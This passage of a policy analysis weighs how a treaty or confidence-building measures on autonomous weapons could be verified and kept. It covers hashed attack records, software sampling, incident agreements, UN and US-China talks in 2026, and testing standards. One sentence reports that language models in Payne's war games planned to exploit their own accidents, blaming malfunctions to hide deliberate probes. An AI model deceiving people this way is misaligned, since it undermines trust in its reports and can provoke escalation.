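The blinding laser protocol shows that a treaty can hold without inspectors, and the submarine rules failed even though violations were obvious. A few cases like these can disprove a sweeping claim, but they don't give the probability that a treaty on autonomous weapons would hold. Even if four out of four similar treaties had succeeded, the true success rate could be only 50 per cent, since four successes in a row would then occur one time in 16.

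The four cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one factor. The laser ban covered a weapon of modest value, had a clear rule and included the major powers, so nobody can say which of these mattered most. Scharre and Lamberth judge that military value matters most in whether states want a limit. That is plausible, but a weapon tends to look more valuable in hindsight if the treaty against it collapsed.

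Assessments of arms control also depend on which cases researchers include. Only six of the 44 entries in Scharre and Lamberth's summary table are outright failures, while Coe and Vaynman call arms control exceedingly rare. The table mostly covers limits that states agreed or at least observed, so it leaves out most failed negotiations. Researchers also classify anti-satellite weapons differently. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit them and failed each time, so Vaynman and Volpe record no agreement. Scharre and Lamberth record a success because both countries cancelled their programmes in the 1980s anyway.

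### Proving that a person chose the target

Many weapons treaties rely on evidence that a violation leaves behind, such as a field full of bomblets. An autonomous attack may leave no such evidence, because wreckage rarely shows whether a person chose the target. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed that armed forces create the evidence by keeping sealed, tamper-evident records of each attack. *ICRAC Working Paper Series launched* (Sauer, 2013) introduced this as a first conceptual sketch of how to verify human control by technical means. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) still defended the idea.

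Such a system could use a hash, a standard cryptographic tool that turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing anything in the file changes the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the file. When a drone attacked, its control station would record the picture the operator saw, the operator's command and the time. It would immediately send the code for this record to an international body, while the army kept the record secret. If another state later complained about the attack, the army would hand over that one record. The body would recompute the code, and a match would show that nobody had altered the record since the attack.

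Showing outsiders only the records of disputed attacks eases the trade-off between transparency and security. Coe and Vaynman also suggest that a third party could do the checking and report only whether a state had complied. But both states would have to trust the third party, and the CIA's penetration of the inspection teams in Iraq gives them a reason not to.

A matching code proves that a record is unaltered, but not that it was true to begin with. An army could let software choose the target and film an officer pressing a button. It could also deny that the drone was its own, which is easier now that about 40 countries have armed uncrewed aircraft. If jamming cuts the link to the drone, the control station's record ends before the attack is over. A log on the drone could cover the last minutes, but a drone that explodes on its target destroys the log.

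In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann add to their scheme routine inspections of the places where armed forces develop, test, make and store remotely operated weapons. They expect national intelligence services to notice any violation large enough to pose a strategic threat. That was reasonable when a large violation meant new factories or bases, but it is much less reliable if an army can convert ten thousand existing drones without building anything.

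The records may be more useful for explaining an accident than for catching a government determined to cheat. A government whose drone has hit the wrong ship wants its rival to believe that the strike was an accident, so it has a strong reason to keep honest records and release them quickly. To influence a crisis, it would have to release them within hours, so the two governments would need to agree in advance on who receives the records and how to read them.

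### Inspecting the software

Inspectors could also examine the weapons themselves. Scharre and Lamberth discuss methods that might one day confirm how a program behaves without exposing the code. More simply, inspectors could examine one approved version closely, compute its hash and check that drones in the field have the same hash. But every legitimate update would change the hash, and armies facing jamming update their software often. The forbidden function also may not be a separate program. Software that marks possible targets for a pilot already performs much of the targeting, and a single setting may determine whether the drone waits for the pilot's decision.

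Checking every drone in a large fleet would be impractical, but checking a small random sample can be effective. If 5 per cent of the fleet carries forbidden software, a random sample of 60 drones has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that carries it, because the chance that all 60 are clean is 0.95^60, or about 5 per cent.

| Situation | Drones checked | Chance of finding at least one violation |
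|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent of the fleet has forbidden software | 60 | 95 per cent |
| 5 per cent has it, but inspectors recognise it only half the time | 60 | 78 per cent |
| 1 per cent has it | 60 | 45 per cent |
| 1 per cent has it | 300 | 95 per cent |
| No drone has it until the inspectors leave | Any number | 0 |

Reliable checks on a sample of 60 drones would make it hard to hide 500 forbidden ones in a declared fleet of 10,000. The checks would miss any drones in an undeclared warehouse, and in a war the results would soon be out of date. Ukraine has reportedly fired about 110 Hornet drones a day, so the drones in a fleet sampled in spring could be gone by summer.

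The last row of the table lists the most serious problem. Specialists call a rapid move from compliance to a militarily useful violation "breakout". A navy that broke out of the interwar limits needed years to build a battleship, which gave its rivals time to respond. An army, however, could pass an inspection with no forbidden software on its weapons and install it that night. Scharre and Lamberth consider inspections a weak solution unless states can find a way to prevent this.

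Two possible remedies for the verification problem are continuous monitoring of a drone's software and limits built into its hardware. A chip could, for example, run only programs digitally signed by an international body. The army that owned the drone could replace the chip, but replacing ten thousand would take time and workers, and spies might notice. A bigger obstacle is that no army wants its drones to depend on a chip that an outsider might be able to switch off during a war. A monitoring link that reported software changes would raise a similar fear, since it might also reveal where the drones were.

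### Limits on range, payload and size

States have often limited what they could easily check, rather than what worried them. Several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missiles, whatever they carried, because it was harder to check which ones had nuclear warheads. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small drones hunting people could ban all small armed drones, piloted or not. States would then not need to check whether a drone's software made it autonomous, but Ukraine and Russia both depend on piloted drones and would have to give those up too.

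Physical limits can also serve some of the same purposes as rules on use. A drone that flies at 150 kilometres an hour and has enough fuel for 30 minutes cannot attack anything more than 75 kilometres from its launch point. A software update cannot change that limit, which still holds if the drone's radio and satellite navigation fail. To extend the range, the owner would have to fit larger tanks or batteries, which takes longer than installing new software and may leave visible signs.

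However, a range limit does not restrict where a drone is launched. Ukraine used lorries to bring short-range drones close to Russian bases and attacked the bombers there. A limit meant to protect bombers or missile launchers from surprise attack would therefore also have to cover whatever carries the drones to the launch point, and no government could agree to limit lorries.

Large uncrewed ships are more promising candidates for arms control. Satellites can see them in port and shipyards take months or years to build them, so a cap on their number or missile capacity would resemble the old limits on battleships. It would also reduce what a navy could destroy in a first strike, whether or not a person approved each shot. The cap would not limit small boats or underwater drones, which a navy can build quickly and store indoors.

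### Restraint without inspectors

Several treaties without formal verification have still restrained states. Scharre and Lamberth's examples include the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, the Geneva Protocol and a 2002 agreement between the United States and Russia to reduce nuclear warheads. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons can fairly object that demanding near-perfect verification would hold it to a higher standard than many arms control agreements have met.

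The bans on expanding bullets and gas had a form of verification, because doctors can recognise the injuries. Treaties whose violations stay hidden have a worse record. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons while building up a huge secret weapons programme, which continued into the 1990s. Without reliable attack records, autonomous targeting is closer to biological weapons than to expanding bullets.

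Fear of retaliation can also restrain states, as it did with poison gas in the Second World War. The major powers had large stocks but hardly used them on the battlefield against enemies who could respond in kind. Either side could have started using gas quickly, since it was already in store, but each knew the other could follow. Two armies that both had autonomous software ready to load might hold back for the same reason, since neither would gain much by loading it first if the other could do so within hours.

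The comparison with gas works only if the first few hours of fighting are not decisive. Gas was unlikely to win a battle against troops with masks, but a surprise attack by autonomous swarms might destroy the forces meant to retaliate. Fear of retaliation is therefore a better safeguard between two armies in a long war than between two fleets at close range in a crisis.

Unwritten understandings are also vulnerable to accidents. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held back from deliberately bombing each other's cities. On 24 August 1940, several German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain retaliated against Berlin, Hitler promised to destroy British cities, and the restraint collapsed. An autonomous weapon that attacked the wrong target could end such an understanding just as quickly.

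Sceptics add that detecting a violation is useless if nobody responds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The history of the INF Treaty partly supports this. Russian tests of forbidden missiles came to light in 2012, but the United States formally accused Russia only in 2014 and suspended its own obligations only in 2019. In the earlier example, B complied if it faced at least a 75 per cent chance of punishment. If A detected 90 per cent of violations but acted on only a third of those it detected, that chance would be 30 per cent.

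An agreement can still be useful when the response to violations is slow. A commentary in War on the Rocks holds that people often misunderstand the effects of violations and that rivals can reach agreements even when relations are tense. Scharre and Lamberth likewise count partly successful treaties as useful, since most treaties have had some violations. For autonomous weapons, the value of an agreement depends largely on how large a violation has to be before it matters. One drone with forbidden software can kill the wrong people but cannot disarm a nuclear power. A government that could reliably detect only large violations might therefore still be safe from a first strike, provided that no software update could turn a small violation into a large one overnight.

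Limits on location are the easiest to verify. If two navies agreed to keep armed uncrewed vessels out of a strait, each could watch for surface vessels with its own radar, aircraft and satellites. Any such vessel that entered the strait would break the agreement whatever software it carried, so neither navy would have to let the other inspect its bases or code. Either navy could still send its vessels back within hours, but the other would see them coming.

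## Transparency and confidence-building measures

A navy watching a strait can see a rival's armed boat enter it but cannot tell whether the boat's satellite navigation has failed or its owner is testing how the other side responds. Confidence-building measures could help a government judge which it is. Because these measures do not limit anyone's weapons, negotiators can skip most of the arguments about definitions and inspections, and a government that would never accept a ban may still agree to answer a rival's calls.

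### Whether information can prevent a crisis

The argument for transparency depends on four assumptions: some crises result from wrong beliefs, the rival government has information that would correct them, it can share that information credibly, and sharing it would harm that government less than the crisis would.

Many crises, however, come from real conflicts of interest. When Ukraine's drones hit Russian bombers in June 2025, Moscow knew who had sent them and why, so a hotline would have made no difference. Accurate information can even make war more likely if a government deterred by a rival's drone swarm learns that the swarm doesn't work. Transparency prevents wars only when the facts are less alarming than what a government feared. This is usually the case after an accident, because nobody in authority intended it.

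A state that uses an autonomous weapon may not have the information about it that a rival needs. CNAS's 2021 paper on confidence-building measures, by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, notes that operators have sometimes misunderstood their automated systems. After an unexpected shot, an honest government may need days to find out what its software did. Until then it can only say that it is investigating, and a government that had fired deliberately would say the same.

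After an unexplained shot by an autonomous weapon, its owner can easily blame a malfunction, but making that claim credible is harder. Economists would call the claim cheap talk, because the owner gives up nothing by making it and would make it whether or not it was true. Suppose that seven of ten unexplained shots are malfunctions and three are deliberate probes. If the owner blames a malfunction every time, the victim learns nothing from the claim, and the chance that any given shot was a probe is still 30 per cent.

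Now suppose both sides have agreed that after a malfunction the owner will hand over its records and withdraw every weapon of that type from the area. Owners do so after six of the seven malfunctions but only one of the three probes, because a probing government usually wants its weapons to stay. A victim that sees the withdrawal can lower its estimate of the chance of a probe to one in seven. If it sees no withdrawal, the estimate rises to two in three. The withdrawal is informative because a guilty government loses more by it than an honest one does. An honest government could still lose a lot by withdrawing in the middle of a crisis, when it may need those weapons.

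Two cases show how much a victim's response to a claimed accident depends on what it already believes. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. Iraq called it a mistake, apologised and later paid the families compensation. Iraq never let American investigators question the pilot, but Washington accepted the explanation because Iraq was already fighting Iran and had no reason to want a war with the United States as well. In early 2023 a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Beijing called it a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course, and Washington called it a spy balloon and shot it down. American officials reportedly came to think that the wind had indeed pushed it off its planned path, so China's explanation may have been partly true, but it did almost nothing to calm the dispute.

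If rivals routinely forgive malfunctions, a government can probe their defences with an autonomous boat and blame the software. Language models in Payne's games produced similar plans to exploit their own accidents. One remedy is to make the government pay compensation and withdraw the weapon whatever caused the incident, so that it gains little by lying.

Transparency can also be a military disadvantage. A captain who does not know how an armed autonomous boat will react may keep his distance, which protects the boat. If its owner announces that it never fires first, the captain can crowd it, board it or tow it away. Secrecy usually matters more to the weaker side. According to *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024), China has refused American invitations to discuss strategic stability partly because it sees the invitations as a plot to make China more vulnerable.

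A state can sometimes reassure another by revealing one fact and little else. Péczeli describes a proposal to invite Russian observers to a test of American missile interceptors. They would use their own instruments to measure the interceptor's speed when its engine burns out, which should show that it is too slow to catch Russia's long-range missiles. A sea trial of an autonomous boat would be much less convincing, because a state can change the boat's software soon after the trial but cannot make an interceptor faster that quickly.

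### Horowitz and Scharre's proposals

Horowitz and Scharre present their measures as preliminary ideas rather than recommendations, and list drawbacks for most of them. Five of the measures directly concern autonomous weapons.

The broadest measure is an "international autonomous incidents agreement". It would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave around other countries' forces, and it would let the militaries involved consult when something went wrong, perhaps through a hotline. Horowitz and Scharre want the rules to be self-enforcing, so that a state that breaks them hurts itself. The ban on refusing to take prisoners works this way, because soldiers who expect to be killed if they surrender will fight to the end. A rival can also watch how a ship behaves without seeing its code. This makes peacetime compliance far easier to check than compliance with a limit on software,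 although a ship that behaves well for years may have another mode for war. The agreement would mainly address misperceptions about the cause of an incident, since officers could compare what happened with what the rules required.

States could also mark autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or a radio signal. These markings would signal a capability by telling others whether a person or software is in control. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath. But tipping the wing reveals real missiles, whereas a marking does not prove that a system is autonomous. A navy might mark a piloted boat as autonomous to keep others away, or leave an autonomous one unmarked. Many systems also switch between modes, so even an honest marking may be out of date or mean different things to different navies. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal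 people trust but misunderstand could be worse than no signal.

Confidence-building measures include notification of deployments within the incidents agreement. Before sending autonomous vessels into disputed waters, a navy would tell its rival and answer questions about how they will behave. This helps clarify the navy's intentions, since a patrol the rival expects looks less like the start of an attack. The rival can check part of the notice by seeing whether the vessels appear where and when it said they would. But a government planning an attack could use notices of routine patrols as cover, and no navy will give notice of an underwater drone whose value depends on staying hidden.

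Keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas would prevent some encounters. Horowitz and Scharre suggest demilitarised zones, airliner routes and waters that several countries claim. The main obstacle, they say, is that a government may fear that agreeing to stay out of an area would weaken its claim to it. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty dealt with a similar problem by providing that nothing done under it would strengthen or weaken any country's territorial claim. A similar clause could work in the South China Sea if the governments there wanted an agreement. An exclusion zone clarifies intentions because nobody can describe an armed boat inside it as a normal patrol, but it cannot show whether the boat is there on orders or because somebody jammed its navigation.

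A state could also, on its own, publish doctrine stating what its autonomous systems will do and what will provoke them. Horowitz and Scharre imagine a country adopting a "shoot-second posture", announcing that its autonomous ships will fire back if attacked but never fire first. If every country did the same, no machine that worked properly would start a fight. Crewless boats suit this rule better than crewed warships because the owner can more easily accept losing one to the first shot. However, a machine that mistakes a flash of sunlight for a missile will fire first even though it is following the rule. Publishing doctrine clarifies a state's intentions and could prevent inadvertent escalation by showing a rival what would provoke a response. It would be less useful after a malfunction, when the weapon has departed from the published rules and the rival wants to know why.

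| Proposal | Main misperception it addresses | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents agreement | Cause | A government breaks the rules on purpose |
| Marking | Capabilities | The marking is false, out of date or misunderstood |
| Notification of deployments | Intentions | Notices become cover for an attack |
| Excluded areas | Intentions | Rivals cannot separate the zone from their territorial claims |
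| Published doctrine | Intentions | Rivals disbelieve it or exploit it |

A government could not learn from any of these measures whether a rival's underwater drones can find its missile submarines. Misjudging this is the most dangerous mistake about capabilities, and it is also what navies are most secretive about. The measures are much better suited to stopping a skirmish between patrols.

### The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement

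Most proposals for an incidents agreement use the one signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972 as their model. During the 1960s the two countries' warships often crowded one another, and their aircraft flew low over the other side's ships. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan.

The agreement told captains to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions and to keep clear of ships they were watching. It banned simulated attacks, such as pointing guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. It also set out signals for dangerous manoeuvres and for submarines exercising nearby, and required advance warning of exercises that might endanger shipping. Officers from the two navies met regularly to review complaints. The agreement did not require either side to give up ships or stay out of any sea.

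American naval officials said in the 1980s that serious incidents had become much rarer than before the agreement. Horowitz and Scharre write more cautiously of its "perceived success". Relations between the two governments were already improving in 1972, so some of the decline might have happened without the agreement. But the navies went on using it in the early 1980s, when relations were very bad, which suggests they found it useful. The agreement could restrain reckless captains, but it did not stop confrontations that a government had ordered. In February 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to sail there.

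Similar agreements elsewhere have had mixed results. The United States and China signed a consultation agreement in 1998 and rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, yet, as Horowitz and Scharre note, incidents continued. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The American and Soviet navies both wanted to sail close to other countries' coasts, so each gained from making such voyages safe. China objects to American surveillance near its coast, so it has less reason to make that surveillance safe.

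China's agreements with India did more good. They did not prevent fighting on the Himalayan border in 2020, but CNAS thinks they probably reduced the number of deaths, because both armies largely followed a rule against using firearms. Soldiers from the two nuclear powers fought with clubs and stones, and the clash did not become a war. Confidence-building measures can therefore be worth having even if they only make incidents less severe.

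Crewless vessels do not fit easily into the 1972 agreement, which defines a warship as having a commanding officer and a crew under naval discipline. An empty boat might not count as one. An amendment could fix the definition, but it would be harder to replace the caution of a crew that wants to survive. A captain who steers towards another ship risks his own life, which gives him a reason to turn away whatever his orders are. The owner of a cheap crewless boat risks only money, and a rival may be just as willing to ram or steal it. In December 2016, a Chinese naval vessel took an American underwater drone in the South China Sea while the ship operating it was nearby. China returned it a few days later. Capturing a boat with American sailors aboard would have been far more dangerous.

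The agreement also relied on two captains being able to talk. Two boats a kilometre apart, approaching each other at 40 knots each, meet in about 24 seconds. If a remote operator needs a minute to notice a radio call, understand it and act, the call has to begin when the boats are about 2.5 kilometres apart, and jamming may prevent it altogether. An autonomous boat would have to recognise the signals itself and answer in a way a human captain understands. The ban on pointing weapons causes another difficulty, because a boat's sensors and gun may routinely track everything nearby, and a destroyer's crew could read that as a threat.

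Software would have some advantages over captains. It wouldn't approach other ships to show off, and engineers can program every boat in a fleet to keep the same minimum distance from them. After an incident, engineers can correct all the boats at once, whereas disciplining one captain may not change how the others behave. But a single bad update could send the whole fleet too close to other ships on the same day.

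Confidence-building measures have drawn some interest in China. Horowitz and Scharre cite a February 2020 article in which Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel in the Chinese army, called for such measures with the United States, including on military AI, and used the 1972 agreement as an example.

### The Political Declaration, the REAIM summits and the United Nations

Most multilateral work on military AI has produced general principles rather than measures like these. The United States led the largest voluntary effort, the Political Declaration of February 2023. By July 2026 it had suspended its work on the declaration, even though many like-minded states had joined, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. Péczeli had warned that states can make informal commitments quickly, because they need neither ratification nor verification, but can reverse or ignore them just as easily.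 A rival reassured by the declaration would now be unsure which parts the United States still intended to follow.

The Dutch government started a separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which includes companies and researchers as well as governments. Summits were held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia calls the process "destructive". Ermert (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that only 35 of 80 states had signed the Spanish summit's recommendations by its end. Kenya plans to host the next summit in Nairobi in April 2027. Such summits can spread good practices among friendly armed forces, but they offer little to two rivals when one does not attend and the other refuses to sign.

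All the rival states belong to the UN General Assembly. In 2024 the Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea, by 159 votes to two with five abstentions, according to HCSS, a Dutch research institute. That resolution led to a report by the Secretary-General and then to a second resolution, 80/58, which the Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that 166 states supported the text in the committee vote a month earlier, while the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi opposed it. According to UNODA, the only meeting the second resolution required was an exchange of views in Geneva, to be followed by a factual summary.

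That exchange took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, and the United States did not attend. US forces had used an AI system called Maven to help identify targets in Iran earlier in the year, so the country probably had more recent experience to share than almost any country that did attend. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary information exchanges. Russia firmly opposed anything binding, and participants largely agreed only that the discussions should continue.

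Most states wanted a permanent UN process, according to Just Security, and several thought it should focus on practical subjects such as confidence-building measures. China supported the idea. Russia was willing to talk if decisions required consensus, and suggested the UN Disarmament Commission as the venue. The United States had already kept that body from meeting formally in 2026 by opposing an agenda item on emerging technologies.

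The lack of consensus matters less for confidence-building measures than for a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union did not need other states' approval for their 1972 agreement, and two navies could exchange deployment notices now without a UN vote. A UN forum could help by agreeing on what markings and signals mean, so that vessels would not need a different code for each navy they met.

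### The United States and China in 2026

The United States showed more interest in direct talks with China. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in May to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described the September round as the first official talks between the two countries devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side. Semafor reported that Bessent had earlier said the talks would be about keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors", which is a very different problem from collisions between naval drones.

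After Xi's visit to Washington in late September, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. If an armed boat with fairly simple software fired on a ship, officials could reasonably disagree about whether either term applied.

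A less noticed promise from the same summit may matter more for autonomous weapons. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, by China's account, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications and crisis prevention between their armed forces. Officers with a working line can use it for an incident involving a drone as easily as for one involving a destroyer, without first deciding whether AI was to blame. But the line only helps if the other side answers, and Beijing declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down the Chinese balloon in February 2023.

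In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose limiting the AI dialogue to a modest exchange of technical practices and avoiding anything like an arms control negotiation. They also recommend that each side send technical experts along with senior officials, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. A narrow agenda makes the talks more likely to survive the next dispute over trade or Taiwan, but it postpones the questions that matter most in a crisis at sea, such as how close an armed boat may come and what its owner must do if it fires.

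Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. The reports rely on Bessent's account, and the written statements released after the talks do not mention such an agreement. If the two presidents did agree to this, they went well beyond the 2024 US-China statement, which concerned only the use of nuclear weapons.

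Bessent's description leaves the scope of the understanding unclear. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Taken literally, the first phrase would rule out the automatic mode of a ship's Phalanx gun, while the second would permit both that and an armed boat that opened fire on a patrol vessel by itself, since few people would call either a major action. A private understanding can still be useful if both leaders give their commanders the same instructions. But if Chinese officers expected a person behind every shot and American officers expected one only behind a major operation, an American boat that fired by itself would look to the Chinese like a deliberate attack.

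## Shared technical standards for testing and behaviour

American and Chinese officers could follow the same instructions more easily if the instructions specified how close an armed boat may come to a foreign ship, or what it must do when it loses its radio link. Engineers write technical standards to state such requirements precisely enough to test. In debates about military AI, the word "standard" has three meanings.

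A test standard sets out how an army or manufacturer must show that a weapon is reliable, for example how many trials it must pass and in what weather. A design standard requires certain functions, such as a log of the weapon's decisions, an abort command or a timer that disables it. A behaviour standard governs how a system acts near foreign forces, much as the international collision regulations govern ships. Under those regulations, two powered ships that meet head-on must both turn to starboard, so each captain can expect the other to turn that way without knowing anything about the other ship's equipment.

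| Kind of standard | How it could prevent accidents | How it could help a rival read an incident | What a rival can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Engineers find faults before the weapon enters service | A known error rate makes a claimed malfunction more or less believable | Published procedures, but rarely the results |
| Design | A fault does less damage if the weapon shuts down | Logs can show what happened | Very little from outside |
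| Behaviour | Vessels keep their distance | A dangerous move stands out | Most of it, by watching |

Suppose a navy announces that its armed boat attacks the wrong target once per 1,000 engagements on average, and then it attacks the wrong target in three of its first 100. At that rate, chance alone would produce that many errors less than once in 6,000 sets of 100 engagements. A rival would have reason to suspect that the attacks were deliberate, that the announced rate was false or that conditions had changed.

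Behaviour standards have the longest history. From the 12th century, European states developed prize law. It governed which ships a captain could attack in wartime, how ships marked themselves and how captors treated crews. CNAS sees a parallel with autonomous systems because those captains also spent long periods unable to receive orders.

### Three thousand trials without a failure

An army needs about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake to show with 95 per cent confidence that a drone attacks a wrong target in fewer than 1 in 1,000 engagements. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of completing n trials without a mistake would be 0.999^n, which falls below 5 per cent at 2,995 trials. If the army allows one mistake, it needs about 4,700 trials, and if it allows two, about 6,300.

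Weapons that meet the required error rate can easily fail such a test. A drone with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would have a 78 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 3,000 trials. Even the required rate of 1 in 1,000 is not especially low for a weapon that armies use in bulk. At that rate, the 10,000 Hornets that Ukraine reportedly fired in three months would have attacked about ten wrong targets.

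The result also applies only to the conditions of the trials. Suppose all 3,000 trials took place in clear weather, and the drone picks a wrong target in one of every 20 attacks in smoke. If a tenth of its attacks in a war happen in smoke, its overall error rate is at least 1 in 200, five times the limit it seemed to meet. Testing it to the same standard in each of ten kinds of conditions would take 30,000 trials.

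Simulation makes it practical to run that many tests, but it measures only how the drone performs in the simulator. Stop Killer Robots cautioned the GGE in March 2026 about testing based on "realistic simulations".

Enemy deception is harder to test for than smoke because an enemy looks for conditions in which the weapon fails. A visual pattern that fools the software might appear by chance in one engagement in 10,000, too rarely for most tests to find it. An enemy that discovers the pattern can paint it on every decoy, and the error rate in those engagements could approach 100 per cent. A third party that wanted two navies to fight could use a similar trick to make one navy's boat fire on the other's ship.

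### Learning systems and opponents nobody has tested

The 3,000 trials are evidence only about the software version that passed them. An army that updates its drones every week would have to run more than 400 trials a day to repeat the full test for each update. Engineers can save effort by rerunning old tests in simulation and reserving live trials for the functions they changed. But retraining a neural network to recognise one vehicle better may make it worse at recognising another, so engineers cannot always tell which functions have changed.

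A weapon that learns during its missions has no fixed version to test. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, a set of recommendations on testing, evaluation, verification and validation by American, Chinese, Indian and European experts, warns that such learning can put a system into "untested states" and make cyberattacks more likely. The simplest remedy is a design standard that keeps the software unchanged from the last test until the end of the mission. The army would lose some ability to adapt to the enemy's tricks, which is the main reason for wanting a weapon that learns.

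Altmann and Sauer pointed out that rival navies cannot test their boats against each other. Even if they could, the number of trials would be daunting. If each navy has 20 types of autonomous system, there are 400 possible pairs, and testing each pair 3,000 times would take 1.2 million trials. An update to either navy's systems would make some of the results out of date.

A behaviour standard makes this problem smaller. Each navy can test its boats against a simulated opponent that follows the agreed rules, and then has to worry mainly about opponents that break them. The standard also has to establish whether an agreed rule or a human operator's order takes priority. On 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. Their compatible collision-avoidance systems had instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. An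 air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend, and they obeyed him, so both aircraft descended. Two autonomous boats could collide in the same way if one followed the agreed rule while a remote operator overrode the other.

### NATO, the IEEE and national requirements

NATO members have gone furthest with common standards, though much of their work still consists of principles. NATO requires every AI application to have well-defined uses and to be tested for safety, security and robustness. Under its revised AI strategy, NATO plans an alliance-wide testing system that would use the test centres of DIANA, its innovation accelerator.

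In February 2023 a NATO review board began work on a certification standard for AI, which it planned to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). The board's plans commit NATO's own bodies to comply with the standard "once issued". NATO lets member states, which own most of the weapons, decide whether to use the board's other tools.

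The alliance has a firmer standard for behaviour in the air. It requires military drones to sense and avoid other aircraft so that they can share the sky with airliners, and it took effect in August 2025 after members had ratified it. According to *First Transatlantic Standard for UAS Integration in Civil Airspace* (2025), a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory called it the first such standard to apply on both sides of the Atlantic.

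The IEEE is a professional association of engineers that also writes standards for technologies such as Wi-Fi. Its white paper on autonomous systems in defence, *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), sets out the technical considerations involved in meeting legal requirements and in establishing who is responsible at each stage of a system's life. A manufacturer cannot certify a drone against a white paper. In 2025 Brazil submitted a working paper to the GGE, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, on using an IEEE "ontological standard" for robotics as a basis for confidence-building. An ontology is a set of precisely defined terms and the relations between them. Common terms would at least help two governments describe an incident in the same way.

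In the United States, the most detailed recent proposal for design standards is in the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June. It would put the time and area limits of Directive 3000.09 into law, so that a later administration could not remove them with a memorandum. Weapons would also have to:

- keep records of target data, decision logic and operators' actions
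- give trained operators a clear way to shut down every function
- refrain, after losing communications, from attacking targets that no operator had selected

The last requirement may leave a gap, because the bill lets an operator select "general classes" beforehand. A drone without a radio link might still be allowed to hunt any tank if its operator had chosen tanks. The Pentagon would also have to watch for changes in a weapon or its surroundings that require new tests or a new legal review.

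Armies are under pressure to buy faster. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and test protocols. They argue that this could even save time, since manufacturers would not have to rebuild products that failed to meet requirements they had not been told about. They also find that states are working out these questions separately, without sharing lessons or using a common vocabulary.

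### What rival powers share

No two rival governments have publicly adopted a common standard for testing autonomous weapons. Some rivals do share standards for behaviour, although these were written on the assumption that a crew is present. The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea apply to American, Chinese and Russian warships, and the United States and China agreed on rules for military encounters in 2014.

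Rivals also share a design standard for mines, weapons that the GGE's characterisation leaves out. A 1996 amendment to the CCW's mine protocol requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to have self-destruct and self-deactivation features, designed so that no more than 1 in 1,000 mines still works after 120 days. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have accepted this rule. Rivals can therefore agree on a numerical standard even for a weapon that nobody controls once it has landed, although no inspector checks whether they meet it.

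The closest thing to a shared test standard is an unofficial document, CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), which lists 22 practices for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Experts, including former officials, spent nearly two years on the recommendations and finished them in December 2024. The practices include testing under conditions as close as possible to real use, testing again before a system moves to a different environment, and checking whether human operators can supervise it in practice. The document also recommends that governments consider standards for investigating serious incidents, including whether anyone outside the country should take part and how to protect secret information.

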